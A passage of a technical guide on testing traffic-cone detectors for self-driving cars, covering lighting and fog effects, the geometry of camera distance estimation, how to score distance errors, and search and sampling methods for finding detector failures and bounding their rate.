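|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | Cameras | 39% | 30% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 86% | 92% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 80% | 90% |

The fall for cameras is plausible, since lidar supplies its own light and cameras don't. The rise for lidar doesn't show that darkness helps, because the two drives took place about a week apart, the layout had changed, and the average barrier returned 133 lidar points at night against 89 by day. Xie and colleagues also trained separate models for day and night, with far fewer labelled barriers at night. When they added general driving data and simulated scenes to the training set, PETR's night-time AP over all evaluated classes rose from 33% to 44%, so some of its weakness at night came from a shortage of training examples.

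Older results show the same difference between sensors. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021), a camera detector's AP on nuScenes fell from 66.8% by day to 41.7% at night, while a lidar detector's rose slightly, from 52.2% to 55.1%. Scenes in nuScenes differ in more than light, and Caesar and colleagues attribute some differences in performance to how objects look in different countries and to different mixes of labelled objects.

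Darkness can also make an object easier to detect. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91% by day and above 99% at night, because flashing lights stand out against a dark scene. It is still unclear whether reflective collars give cones a similar advantage. Racing research has not answered this question either. *Lightweight LiDAR-Based Cone Detection Framework Using Random Forest for Formula Student Driverless* (2026) reports 99% precision and 98% recall on cones, but its system has not been tested in rain or fog.

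### Image filters and real light

Filters avoid the problem of mismatched scenes by altering the same image in graded steps. *RoboFusion* (2024) describes two widely used sets, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which apply 27 kinds of artificial corruption to camera and lidar data from existing recordings. Anyone can repeat these tests exactly, but the published scores give little information about cones. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results for cars on KITTI-C and an average over ten classes on nuScenes-C, so a 30-point fall for cones alone would lower the average by only 3 points.

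A darkening filter also leaves out much of what happens at night. A pixel that collects N photons has random noise of about √N, so the noise is 1% of the signal with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. Dividing a daytime image's pixel values by 100 makes it just as dark but keeps the noise at 1%. The filter doesn't add light from headlights, brighten the collars that reflect it or move the shadows.

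Fog filters need the distance to every pixel. The standard model mixes the colour of an object with the colour of the haze:

observed colour = t × object colour + (1 − t) × haze colour, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance and β is the density of the haze. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* gives a visibility of 200 to 500 m for the Harmattan, a West African dust haze. If visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, a visibility of 200 m means β is about 0.02 per metre. At that density, a cone 30 m away keeps 56% of its contrast and one 60 m away keeps 31%. A filter that adds the same grey haze to the whole image would reduce the contrast of both cones equally. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that fog and rain also disturb lidar, whereas strong sunlight mainly affects cameras. A test of a fusion detector therefore has to alter both sensors' data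 consistently.

The best way to check a filter is to use a real scene in which only the light changes. A team can park the test car in front of a row of cones in the afternoon and record until after dark, with a light meter beside the cones. Taking several exposures at each light level separates the effect of camera settings from the effect of light. Covering the reflective collars on half of the cones, and swapping the covers between recordings, shows how the collars affect detection in daylight and in headlights. If work vehicles with flashing lights may be nearby, the team should record video, not just single frames. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four detectors on a car with emergency lights, and their confidence scores varied more widely when the lights flashed in the dark.

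## Measuring errors in estimated distance

A detector can find a cone under every perturbation and still misjudge how far away it is. In the Berkeley crash, the car started its lane change too early because it estimated a distance of 14.5 m instead of 30 m. An image contains several cues to distance, and each fails under different perturbations, so it helps to work out the geometry before testing a network.

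### Distance from size and from the ground

The first cue is apparent height. Rearranging the earlier formula for a cone's height in the image gives its distance, where f is the focal length, H the true height and h the height in pixels:

Z = f × H ÷ h

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.7 m cone that appears 23.3 pixels tall is 1,000 × 0.7 ÷ 23.3 = 30 m away. This formula works only if the network has the correct height for the cone.

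The second cue is the ground contact point, the place in the image where the cone meets the road. If the road is flat, the camera is level and Y metres above the road, and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, the distance is

Z = f × Y ÷ y

For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the base of the same cone appears 50 pixels below the horizon in the image, so its distance is 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 50 = 30 m. This formula requires the camera's height and pitch, but not the object's size. The table shows the distance each formula gives for a cone that is actually 30 m away.

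| Source of error | From apparent height | From contact point |
|---|---|---|
| Height or contact point measured one pixel too large | 28.8 m | 29.4 m |
| Height or contact point measured one pixel too small | 31.3 m | 30.6 m |
| Camera tilted up by 1°, uncorrected | 30 m | 22 m |
| Camera tilted down by 1°, uncorrected | 30 m | 46 m |
| Road rises steadily by 1% between car and cone | 30 m | 37.5 m |
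| Cone is 1.07 m tall, not 0.7 m | 19.6 m | 30 m |
| Cone has fallen over and is 0.3 m high | 70 m | 30 m |

A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by roughly Z² ÷ (f × H) for the first formula and Z² ÷ (f × Y) for the second. Both distance errors grow with the square of the distance. At 10 m they are 0.14 m and 0.07 m, and at 60 m they are 5.1 m and 2.4 m. The contact point is the more precise cue here because the camera is mounted at more than twice the cone's height.

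Pitch can easily cancel that advantage. Hard braking can tip a car forward by 2.5°, which would leave the contact point only 6 pixels below the horizon's usual position in the image. The second formula would then give a distance of about 240 m to the cone. A network can avoid this error by finding the true horizon in each image or by using the cone's size instead.

### Which cue MonoDepth used

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon tested MonoDepth, a 2017 network that estimates a distance for every pixel. It had been trained on KITTI, a public dataset of road scenes. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others so as to appear farther away, at up to three times the original distance. In one set of images, both the object's size and its vertical position matched the new distance. In another set only the position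 matched, and in the third only the size did.

MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance when a car's position and size in the image both changed. They were slightly too large and varied more when only the position changed. They did not change when only the size did, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size. MonoDepth therefore depended mainly on the point where the car meets the ground, which made camera pitch important.

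Van Dijk and de Croon measured the response to pitch by comparing the true horizon with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's estimates for the road. A slope of 1 between the two would mean full correction for pitch, and a slope of 0 would mean no correction. The slope was 0.60 for natural variation between KITTI images and 0.71 for images cropped to imitate pitch. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed. A similar test with tilted crops showed that MonoDepth also corrected only partly for roll, the sideways tilt of the camera.

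For the cone at 30 m, a slope of 0.71 would leave 29% of a 1° pitch uncorrected, or about 5 pixels. The estimated distance would then be 27 m or 33 m, depending on the direction of the tilt, compared with 22 m or 46 m with no correction. The remaining error is much smaller, but still larger than the error caused by mismeasuring the cone's height by one pixel.

Colour mattered much less. The table shows MonoDepth's results on altered KITTI images, with the error as a share of the true distance.

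| Images | Average relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 13.0% | 83.1% |
| False colours with the original brightness | 12.8% | 81.6% |
| Unrealistic flat colours without texture | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Each object in the average colour of its class | 24.4% | 69.1% |

Realistic flat colours gave worse results than unrealistic ones, so contrast between neighbouring areas probably matters more than the colours themselves. An orange car that makes a detector miss a cone might have little effect on a separate depth network. But these scores average over whole images, where a cone covers very few pixels, so they could easily fail to show an effect on cones.

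MonoDepth also missed some unfamiliar objects. Its depth map showed flat road where a fridge and a dog had been pasted onto the road. Both appeared once van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow underneath, although the fridge was visible only up to the gap between its two doors. MonoDepth detected pasted triangles even without a familiar texture, and seemed to estimate their distance from their lowest point. A car's bottom and side edges alone were almost enough for MonoDepth to detect it, but without the bottom edge, the car appeared as two thin, separate objects.

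The results for triangles are encouraging for cones, which have a similar outline. The shadow result is a reason to vary the contrast between the cone's base and the road, for example by testing a dark base on fresh asphalt under an overcast sky, where there is hardly any shadow.

An engineer can repeat the experiment with cones. A mismatch between size and position would spoil an ordinary test image, but here it reveals which cue the network follows. Starting from the cone at 30 m, the edits would be:

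| Edit | Height | Contact point below horizon | Distance from size | Distance from contact point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge only | 35 pixels | 50 pixels | 20 m | 30 m |
| Move down only | 23 pixels | 75 pixels | 30 m | 20 m |
| Enlarge and move down | 35 pixels | 75 pixels | 20 m | 20 m |

If the estimate for the first edit is 28 m, it has moved a fifth of the way towards the distance implied by size. The third edit is a control. If the network's estimate there isn't about 20 m, the pasting itself is probably affecting the result.

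### Newer networks

MonoDepth is one old network trained on one dataset, and newer networks may behave differently. *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures* (Bae, Hwang and Im, 2023) compared depth networks on images with altered textures. Convolutional networks relied more on texture and transformers more on shape, and the networks that relied on texture did worse on unfamiliar data. *DepthCues* (2024) tests large vision models on six cues, including size and height in the image. Models trained to estimate depth did best on average. However, a model can recognise a cue without relying on it, so the benchmark doesn't show which cue a model follows when two conflict.

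In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) built the cues into the network instead of inferring them afterwards. They trained four versions. The first was an ordinary network. The second was adjusted for focal length so that it could use size consistently. The third predicted the contact point and converted it to a distance using the camera's height and pitch. The fourth combined the second and third. The table gives the average relative error of each version after training on KITTI alone.

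| Test dataset | Ordinary | Size | Contact point | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| DrivingStereo | 25.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Waymo | 31.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| Argoverse | 46.3% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 10.5% |
| DDAD | 16.1% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 11.8% |

The four versions are almost equally accurate on KITTI, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show which cue a network uses. They differ noticeably only with other cameras and streets. The contact point has its clearest advantage on Waymo, whose camera is 2.1 m above the road, compared with 1.7 m for KITTI.

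The combined version estimates an uncertainty for each distance and gives more weight to the more certain one:

Z = (u₂ × Z₁ + u₁ × Z₂) ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

Suppose the camera tilts down by 1°, so that the estimated distance is Z₁ = 30 m from size and Z₂ = 46 m from the contact point. If the network detects the error and sets the uncertainties to u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 6, the combined estimate is 34 m. If it sets both to 2, the combined estimate is 38 m. When Koledić and colleagues added random errors to the camera's stored height and pitch, the combined version lost less accuracy than the contact-point version. However, the network could not check the stored values, and its uncertainties did not fully compensate for the errors.

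Some recent detectors rely explicitly on size to estimate distance. *MonoMIP* (Ulurak and Kıraç, 2026) describes a single-camera detector that calculates distance as f × H ÷ h, using its own estimates of the object's true height H and apparent height h, then adds a learned correction. This makes it sensitive to errors in the stored focal length f. An error of 2.5% cut its AP for cars on KITTI from 25.8% to 15.4% or 14.2%, depending on its direction. Most of this loss came from the size formula, since changing the focal length there alone cut AP to about 17%.

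Such a small error causes such a large loss partly because KITTI's scoring rule requires the predicted and true 3D boxes of a car to have an IoU of at least 0.7. At 30 m, a 2.5% error is 0.75 m. For a car 4 m long, a shift of that size along its length reduces the IoU to 3.25 ÷ 4.75 = 0.68, so the detection counts as a miss even if the box is otherwise perfect.

### Changes in camera height

A manufacturer may want to use one detector in a small car, an SUV and a truck, whose cameras sit at different heights. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated this in CARLA. They trained a single-camera detector, GUP Net, on images from car height and tested it with the camera up to 0.70 m lower or 0.76 m higher. They also tested a version that calculated distance from the object's contact point with the ground and the camera's new height, and one that averaged this distance with the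 detector's own estimate inside the network. A positive error means that the estimated distance is too large. The AP figures are for cars, with a required IoU of 0.7.

| Source of distance | Mean error, 0.70 m lower | Mean error, 0.76 m higher | AP, 0.70 m lower | AP, 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directly | +0.53 m | −0.63 m | 9% | 7% |
| Contact point | −0.80 m | +0.55 m | 1% | 5% |
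| Average of the two | +0.07 m | −0.02 m | 19% | 27% |
| Learned directly, trained at the new height | +0.03 m | +0.03 m | 71% | 62% |

The example cone helps explain why the first two rows have opposite errors. If the camera rises from 1.5 m to 2.26 m, the contact point of a cone at 30 m moves from 50 to 75 pixels below the horizon. A network that has learned the relationship between position and distance for a 1.5 m camera estimates 20 m, because a lower contact point would mean a closer cone at that height. A network that uses the new height but still places the contact point 50 pixels below the horizon estimates 45 m. The average of the two estimates is 33 m. Real networks adjust partly, so their errors are smaller.

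Kumar and colleagues also offer a proof of the two trends, but the part about the contact point is doubtful. It treats a term as negligible that, for a camera raised from 1.5 m to 2.26 m, is half as large as the term it is added to. If the term is kept, the formula gives the correct distance at any camera height. The measured trend is real, but it more likely comes from a misplaced contact point than from the geometry.

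Averaging almost removes the mean error, but AP stays far below that of a detector trained at the new height. Distance estimates that are too far and too near can cancel in the mean even when most individual boxes are still wrong.

To find the main source of error, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of GUP Net's output with the true values. With the camera 0.76 m higher, substituting the true distance alone raised AP from 7% to 39%. Substituting the true sideways position raised it only to 13%, and the true dimensions of the cars did not help. Engineers could use the same method to check whether a cone detector's errors come from its distance estimates.

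The method has not yet worked on real images. When GUP Net was trained on nuScenes, whose camera is 1.51 m high, it reached an average precision (AP) of 0.02% for cars in recordings from a robot with a camera at 0.75 m. Averaging raised the AP to 0.30%, while a detector trained on the robot's own recordings reached 28.6%. The streets and cameras also differed between the two datasets, so camera height was not the only cause of the low AP.

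Smaller errors in height are more relevant to a car in daily use. Ulurak and Kıraç left the images unchanged and altered the camera height that MonoMIP used in its calculations. An error of 0.10 m lowered AP by 2.3 or 3.2 points, depending on its direction, and an error of 0.20 m lowered it by 3.9 or 6.6 points. By the contact-point formula, a 0.10 m error in the height of the 1.5 m camera changes the estimated distance to a cone 30 m away by 2 m. Passengers and luggage might lower the camera by 3 cm, which would change the estimate by 0.6 m. MonoMIP's tests did not cover pitch or sloping roads.

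Detectors with several cameras have the same problem. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) used CARLA to record every scene with two sets of six cameras at once, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were closer together and 50 cm lower. Moving a detector from one set-up to the other lowered its AP by 19.6 points on average. The table shows results on the subcompact's images.

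| Detector | AP, trained on subcompact | AP, trained on SUV | Translation error, trained on subcompact | Translation error, trained on SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1% | 50.8% | 0.45 m | 0.61 m |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6% | 48.8% | 0.49 m | 0.62 m |
| DETR3D | 46.1% | 29.7% | 0.67 m | 0.89 m |
| BEVDet | 41.9% | 29.4% | 0.62 m | 1.05 m |
| PETR | 43.6% | 14.9% | 0.74 m | 1.25 m |
| StreamPETR | 52.7% | 17.3% | 0.61 m | 1.22 m |

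The true increase in translation error is probably larger, because the nuScenes rules leave out boxes more than 2 m from a real object. Embacher and colleagues attribute the stability of the two BEVFormer versions to their design. Both versions start from fixed points on a grid around the car and use the known camera positions to look up the matching image features. PETR and StreamPETR learn more of this relationship from the training images, so they fit one set-up too closely.

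Embacher and colleagues re-rendered the SUV images from the subcompact's viewpoint and trained on them. The average loss on the subcompact fell from 18.5 to 7.8 points, and StreamPETR's translation error fell from 1.22 m to 0.63 m. The dataset has no labelled cones, and the 50 cm difference between the two vehicles is too large to count as a small change in pose. The results are still a good reason to repeat every cone test after moving a camera.

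### Locating a cone from its keypoints

Racing teams can use a more direct method, because they know the exact shape of their cones. *Real-time 3D Traffic Cone Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Dhall, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) describes a single-camera system for a driverless student racing car. The YOLOv2 detector first draws a box around each cone. A second network then finds seven keypoints inside the box: the tip, the two bottom corners, and the four corners of the stripe. Finally, the Perspective-n-Point algorithm estimates the cone's position and orientation by fitting a 3D model of the cone to the keypoints.

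The network also uses a geometric rule during training. The tip, two stripe corners and a bottom corner lie on a straight line along each side of the cone. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, the cross-ratio

(d₁₃ ÷ d₁₄) ÷ (d₂₃ ÷ d₂₄)

is the same in the image as on the real cone, whatever the viewpoint. For these cones it is 1.394, and training penalises keypoints that give a different value.

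This method also estimates distance from apparent size, but it uses seven measured points instead of one height. The estimate does not depend on the camera's pitch or assume a flat road, but it does require a model that matches the cone's dimensions. A cone of the same shape but 10% taller would appear about 10% closer than it is. Public roads have cones of many designs, so the system would have to recognise the design first.

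Dhall and colleagues compared their estimates with lidar for 104 cones between 4 and 18 m away. The average difference was about 0.5 m at 10 m and 1 m at 16 m, or 5% and 6% of the distance. They also moved the edges of YOLOv2's boxes at random to see how much the second network depended on them. With changes of up to 20% of the box size, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 1 m at 15 m. If the system had calculated distance directly from the height of the box, a box 20% too tall would have given an estimate of 12.5 m for a cone 15 m away.

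These distance errors cover only the cones that the system detected. In a separate test on about 300 images, YOLOv2's recall was 71%, so it missed 29% of the cones. The team had chosen settings that limited false detections, because these could send the car off the track.

Baidachna, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *UNet-Based Keypoint Regression for 3D Cone Localization in Autonomous Racing*, improved the keypoint step with a new network based on UNet, a design that keeps fine spatial detail. They labelled six points on each of about 25,000 cone images, kept the best 20,000, and used them to train the new network and a copy of Dhall and colleagues' network. The mean squared error was 3.4 square pixels for the new network and 6.3 for the older design. Their scores for placing keypoints within three pixels of the correct position were 0.83 and 0.42. The new network performed poorly in about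 3% of cases, typically because the box cut off part of the cone or several cones stood close together.

Their system gets distance from two cameras, not from the size of the cone. If the cameras are T metres apart and the keypoints are on average D pixels further left in one image than in the other, then

Z = f × T ÷ D

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.12 m apart, the disparity D is 4 pixels for a cone at 30 m. A one-pixel error in D would change the estimated distance to 24 m or 40 m, a far larger error than one pixel causes in either single-camera formula. Averaging over six keypoints reduces the error only if the keypoints' errors are at least partly independent. Baidachna and colleagues report keypoint accuracy mainly in pixels, so their system's distance errors in metres are hard to compare with those of the earlier system.

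Keypoints have another advantage for testing, because a proof that each stays within a few pixels can be turned into a limit on the position error.

### Scoring distance errors

The basic measure is the signed error, which is the estimated distance minus the true distance. In the Berkeley crash it was 14.5 − 30 = −15.5 m. Dividing by the true distance gives the relative error, −52%. The sign matters because a car brakes too late if a cone seems too far away, and may brake or swerve unnecessarily if it seems too close.

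For a group of cones, the mean signed error shows whether the estimates lean one way. The standard deviation shows how widely they spread, and the mean absolute error shows how large they are regardless of direction. None of these includes cones that the detector missed. Here are invented results for three detectors, each tested on ten cones at 30 m:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
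| Cones found | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Individual errors | Five of +3 m, five of −3 m | All −2 m | Three of +0.5 m, three of −0.5 m |
| Mean signed error | 0 m | −2 m | 0 m |
| Standard deviation | 3 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Mean absolute error | 3 m | 2 m | 0.5 m |
| Cones missed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cones found and placed within 2.5 m | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A looks as good as C and better than B by mean signed error, but B's constant error is easy to correct, unlike A's scattered errors. C has the smallest absolute error but misses four cones. In the last row, a missed cone counts as a failure, so a detector can't improve its score by missing difficult cones. The ranking depends on the limit, and C would be best at 1 m.

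Missed cones can also make a harmful perturbation look helpful. Suppose a detector finds 80 nearby cones with a mean absolute error of 0.5 m and 20 distant ones with a mean absolute error of 3 m, for an overall mean of 1.0 m. In dimmer light, the error for the nearby cones rises to 0.6 m and the detector misses all the distant ones. The overall mean falls to 0.6 m, although the detector does worse on both groups. Engineers should compare errors only for cones detected both before and after the change, and report the number of lost cones alongside the result. In this example, the mean error for the 80 cones detected both times rises from 0.5 to 0.6 m, and 20 cones are lost.

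Perturbations of equal size in opposite directions can produce a mean distance error that isn't zero. With the contact-point formula, tilting the camera up and down by 1° gives errors of about −8 m and +16 m, which average to +4 m. Inverse distance, 1 ÷ Z, avoids this because it changes in proportion to the position of the contact point, in this example by 0.012 per metre in each direction. It is therefore the better scale for checking whether a network corrects for pitch, but metres are more useful for judging the effect on the car.

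Results should be reported separately for each range of distances, such as 0 to 10 m, 10 to 20 m and 20 to 30 m, because a single average depends heavily on how many distant cones the test contains. Errors along the camera's line of sight should also be reported separately from sideways errors. At 30 m, a sideways error of one pixel moves the estimated position by only 3 cm, while an error of one pixel in the cone's height changes the estimated distance by more than a metre. Translation error combines the two, so it can't show whether the estimate puts a cone in the wrong lane or merely too far ahead.

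The true distance also needs a fixed definition. Lidar measures the near surface of a cone, while most 3D detectors predict its centre, which for an average nuScenes cone is up to 0.2 m farther away. This difference is under 1% of the distance at 30 m but up to 4% at 5 m, which is nearly as much as the total error Dhall and colleagues measured at that distance.

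## Searching for failures, estimating their frequency and retraining

An engineer can test only a tiny share of all possible scenes. To learn whether a detector can miss a cone, and under what conditions, the engineer should concentrate on scenes where it seems likely to fail. But to estimate how often it misses cones, the engineer has to sample each kind of scene in proportion to how often it occurs on the road, although most of these tests will find no failures.

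### Grid, random and Halton sampling

A grid tests every combination of a few fixed values for each factor. With three values for each of seven factors, it requires 2,187 scenes but covers only three camera angles. The same number of random scenes would cover 2,187 camera angles, but with gaps and clusters among the values.

A Halton sequence fills the gaps in a fixed order. For one factor, it takes the points 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on along the range. For the next, it divides the range by three instead of two, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. If a cone may stand up to 0.2 m to either side of its usual place and lean by up to 5°, the first four scenes are:

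| Scene | Sideways position | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.7° |
| 2 | −0.10 m | 3.3° |
| 3 | +0.10 m | 0.6° |
| 4 | −0.15 m | 2.2° |

A Halton sequence uses the next prime number for each further factor, so when there are many factors, a short sequence can miss much of the range of the later ones. VerifAI's example settings for the cone scene have 13 factors. The last one uses 41, and its first 20 values are 1/41 to 20/41, so a plain Halton sequence that stops after 20 runs, the tutorial's default, would never reach the upper half of that factor's range. Versions that shuffle the order of the values avoid this.

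Testing a detector on evenly spread positions makes it easy to map where it fails. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) pasted a Honda Civic onto a picture of a country road at 1,000 positions, using a Halton sequence to spread them evenly. SqueezeDet, the kind of network later used in the cone experiment, generally had high confidence but had a blind spot on the right of the road. YOLO's confidence fell as the car got farther away, and it had a blind spot on the far left. The test used only one car and one background, so the map may look quite different for other scenes.

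### An adaptive search on a cone scene

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. The cross-entropy method does this by changing the probability of each value. Suppose an engineer wants to find scenes in which a detector misses a cone, and the search can vary the colour of the car behind it. The score for each scene is the confidence of the best box on the cone minus the threshold of 0.3, so a negative score means a miss, much like a negative robustness value. The search then repeats these steps:

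1. Draw 50 scenes, at first with every colour equally likely.
2. Render the scenes, run the detector and calculate the scores.
3. Take the ten scenes with the lowest scores and count the colours in them.
4. Set each colour's new probability halfway between its old probability and its share of those ten scenes.

Two rounds with invented results could look like this:

| Car colour | Starting probability | Lowest ten, round 1 | New probability | Lowest ten, round 2 | New probability |
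|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 1 | 15% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Silver | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 5% |
| Blue | 20% | 1 | 15% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Red | 20% | 3 | 25% | 2 | 22.5% |
| Orange | 20% | 5 | 35% | 8 | 57.5% |

The search keeps half of the old probability so that it still tries some white cars, in case the system also fails in a rare scene with one of them. For a numerical factor, such as the cone's distance, the search divides the range into intervals and treats each one like a colour.

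This version updates each factor separately, so it cannot represent combinations. If a detector misses orange cones in front of orange cars and lime-green cones in front of lime-green cars, the search will favour both colours for cones and for cars, but about half of its scenes will pair different colours.

Bayesian optimisation makes better use of each test, which helps when simulations are slow. It predicts the score of every untested scene from the scenes tested so far, using a statistical model (usually a Gaussian process) that assumes similar scenes have similar scores. The model also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. In the version that Dreossi and colleagues described in 2017, the next scene is the one with the lowest value of

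μ − √β × σ

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and β sets how much the search favours unfamiliar scenes. With √β = 2, three candidates might compare as follows:

| Candidate | μ | σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange car, many similar scenes tested | +0.05 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Red car, few similar scenes tested | +0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Silver car, some similar scenes tested | +0.40 | 0.05 | +0.30 |

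The search tests the red car next, even though the orange car has the lower predicted score. When scenes vary in many factors, few tested scenes are close to any new one, so the predictions become less useful.

Adaptive searches often return many versions of one failure. In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues recommend adaptive search for finding similar counterexamples quickly, and random or Halton sampling for finding diverse ones. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in a slight turn of a piece of luggage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only 4 were distinct and the other 48 differed from them only in irrelevant objects. The number of counterexamples therefore means little without the number of different problems they represent.

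### Searching for several kinds of failure

In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) extended the toolkit to handle several requirements at once, such as that a car keep its distance from each of three cones it passes. The user ranks the requirements, and the search gives priority to runs that violate the more important ones. If the ranking doesn't determine which of two runs is worse, the search keeps both.

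To avoid getting stuck on one failure, the search gives each interval of a factor's range a value and tests the interval with the highest one:

share of its runs that were counterexamples + √(2 × ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of runs and n is the number of runs in the interval. After 100 runs, an interval with 12 counterexamples in 40 runs has a value of 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. An interval with none in 5 runs has a value of 1.36, so the search tries it next.

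Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a simulated crossroads, where a car had to stay at least 5 m from each of five other cars. With the five requirements ranked and five simulations running in parallel, the search made the car violate all five. Without a ranking, it made the car violate four. When the team combined the requirements into one that was violated only if all five were, a cross-entropy search found no violations, presumably because partial success didn't count. These tests concerned driving in traffic, not detection.

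### The share of failures in a search

Suppose the detector in the colour example misses 20% of cones in front of orange cars and 1% in front of all others, and that 1% of cars on the road are orange. Its failure rate on the road is then

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.2%

After two rounds, 57.5% of the search's scenes contain an orange car, so it misses

0.575 × 20% + 0.425 × 1% = 11.9%

of the cones. The detector is the same, but the search makes its failure rate look ten times higher.

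*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. The researchers tested commercial truck-driving software in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They added errors to the truck's perception of the other vehicle's position. At a distance of 30 m, the errors along the road had a standard deviation of 1.6 m.

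| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose errors that lead to a collision, with a reward for choosing likely ones. The diffusion method generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains its generator on those, and repeats. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but its error sequences were far more likely under the noise model. Neither 3.1% nor 94.6% is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. The perception errors were artificial, so the study tested how the planner responds to them, not how often a detector makes them.

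Other recent methods direct tests towards likely failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, which predicts risky moments in simulated drives and concentrates tests on them. It raised the failure rate by 187% for one driving system and 37% for another, compared with random selection. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses predicted robustness values to steer a diffusion model towards failures. The model generates the environment and the system's behaviour together.

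Weighting can turn the results of a directed search into an estimate of the road rate, provided the engineer knows how likely each scene is in the search and on the road. This is importance sampling. Suppose the colour search runs 1,000 more scenes with its final probabilities and finds 115 misses with orange cars and 4 with other colours, which we can treat as one group. Each miss counts in proportion to how common its scene is on the road compared with the search:

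(115 × 1% ÷ 57.5% + 4 × 99% ÷ 42.5%) ÷ 1,000 = 1.1%

That estimate is close to the true rate, but most of it comes from only four misses. One more miss with a silver car would raise it by 0.23 percentage points. A search that concentrates on one problem can therefore make the overall estimate less precise. If the search had stopped trying silver cars, no weighting could have accounted for the misses it didn't observe.

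*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a version of this method with guaranteed error limits for a finite number of runs. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) adapted Bayesian search to also estimate the probability of failure, and tried it on a network that detects runways.

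### Bounding the failure rate with random tests

Random tests need no weights if the engineer draws the scenes from the conditions the car will meet. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this falls to 5% when p is just under 1%:

(1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a detector completes 300 random runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this approximation, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such runs. If 3 of 300 runs fail, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.2% to 2.9%.

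The runs have to be independent. Three hundred frames from ten drives don't count as 300 independent runs, because a cone that the detector misses in one frame is probably hard to detect in the next. If all frames from a drive succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent runs, and the upper limit is 26%. Halton scenes aren't independent either, since each fills a gap left by the others. Viswanadha and colleagues treated their Halton runs as approximately random to calculate confidence intervals, but did not do so for their directed searches.

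The limit also applies only to the distribution that the engineer sampled. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 runs without a collision put the rate below 0.15% for that cut-in manoeuvre with those random errors, not for motorway driving in general. If every test scene has a white or silver car behind the cones, even a million successes give no limit on the failure rate with orange cars. If the scenes do include orange cars, but behind only one cone in 500, a detector that misses all of those cones and no others has a 55% chance of passing 300 runs.

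Very low rates would require too many random runs, so some engineers use subset simulation, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes as splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of scenes score below 0.4, 10% of those score below 0.2, and 10% of those score below 0, the failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Each step needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of about 10%. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques but find them difficult when scenes have many factors.

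### Finding patterns in the counterexamples

To learn why a detector fails, engineers collect the failing scenes, called counterexamples, in an error table with a row for each scene and a column for each property. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed a table of 500 scenes in which the detector squeezeDet had missed cars or falsely reported them. For properties without a natural order, such as car model, they looked for the values that occurred together most often. One combination, a white car seen from behind on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times.

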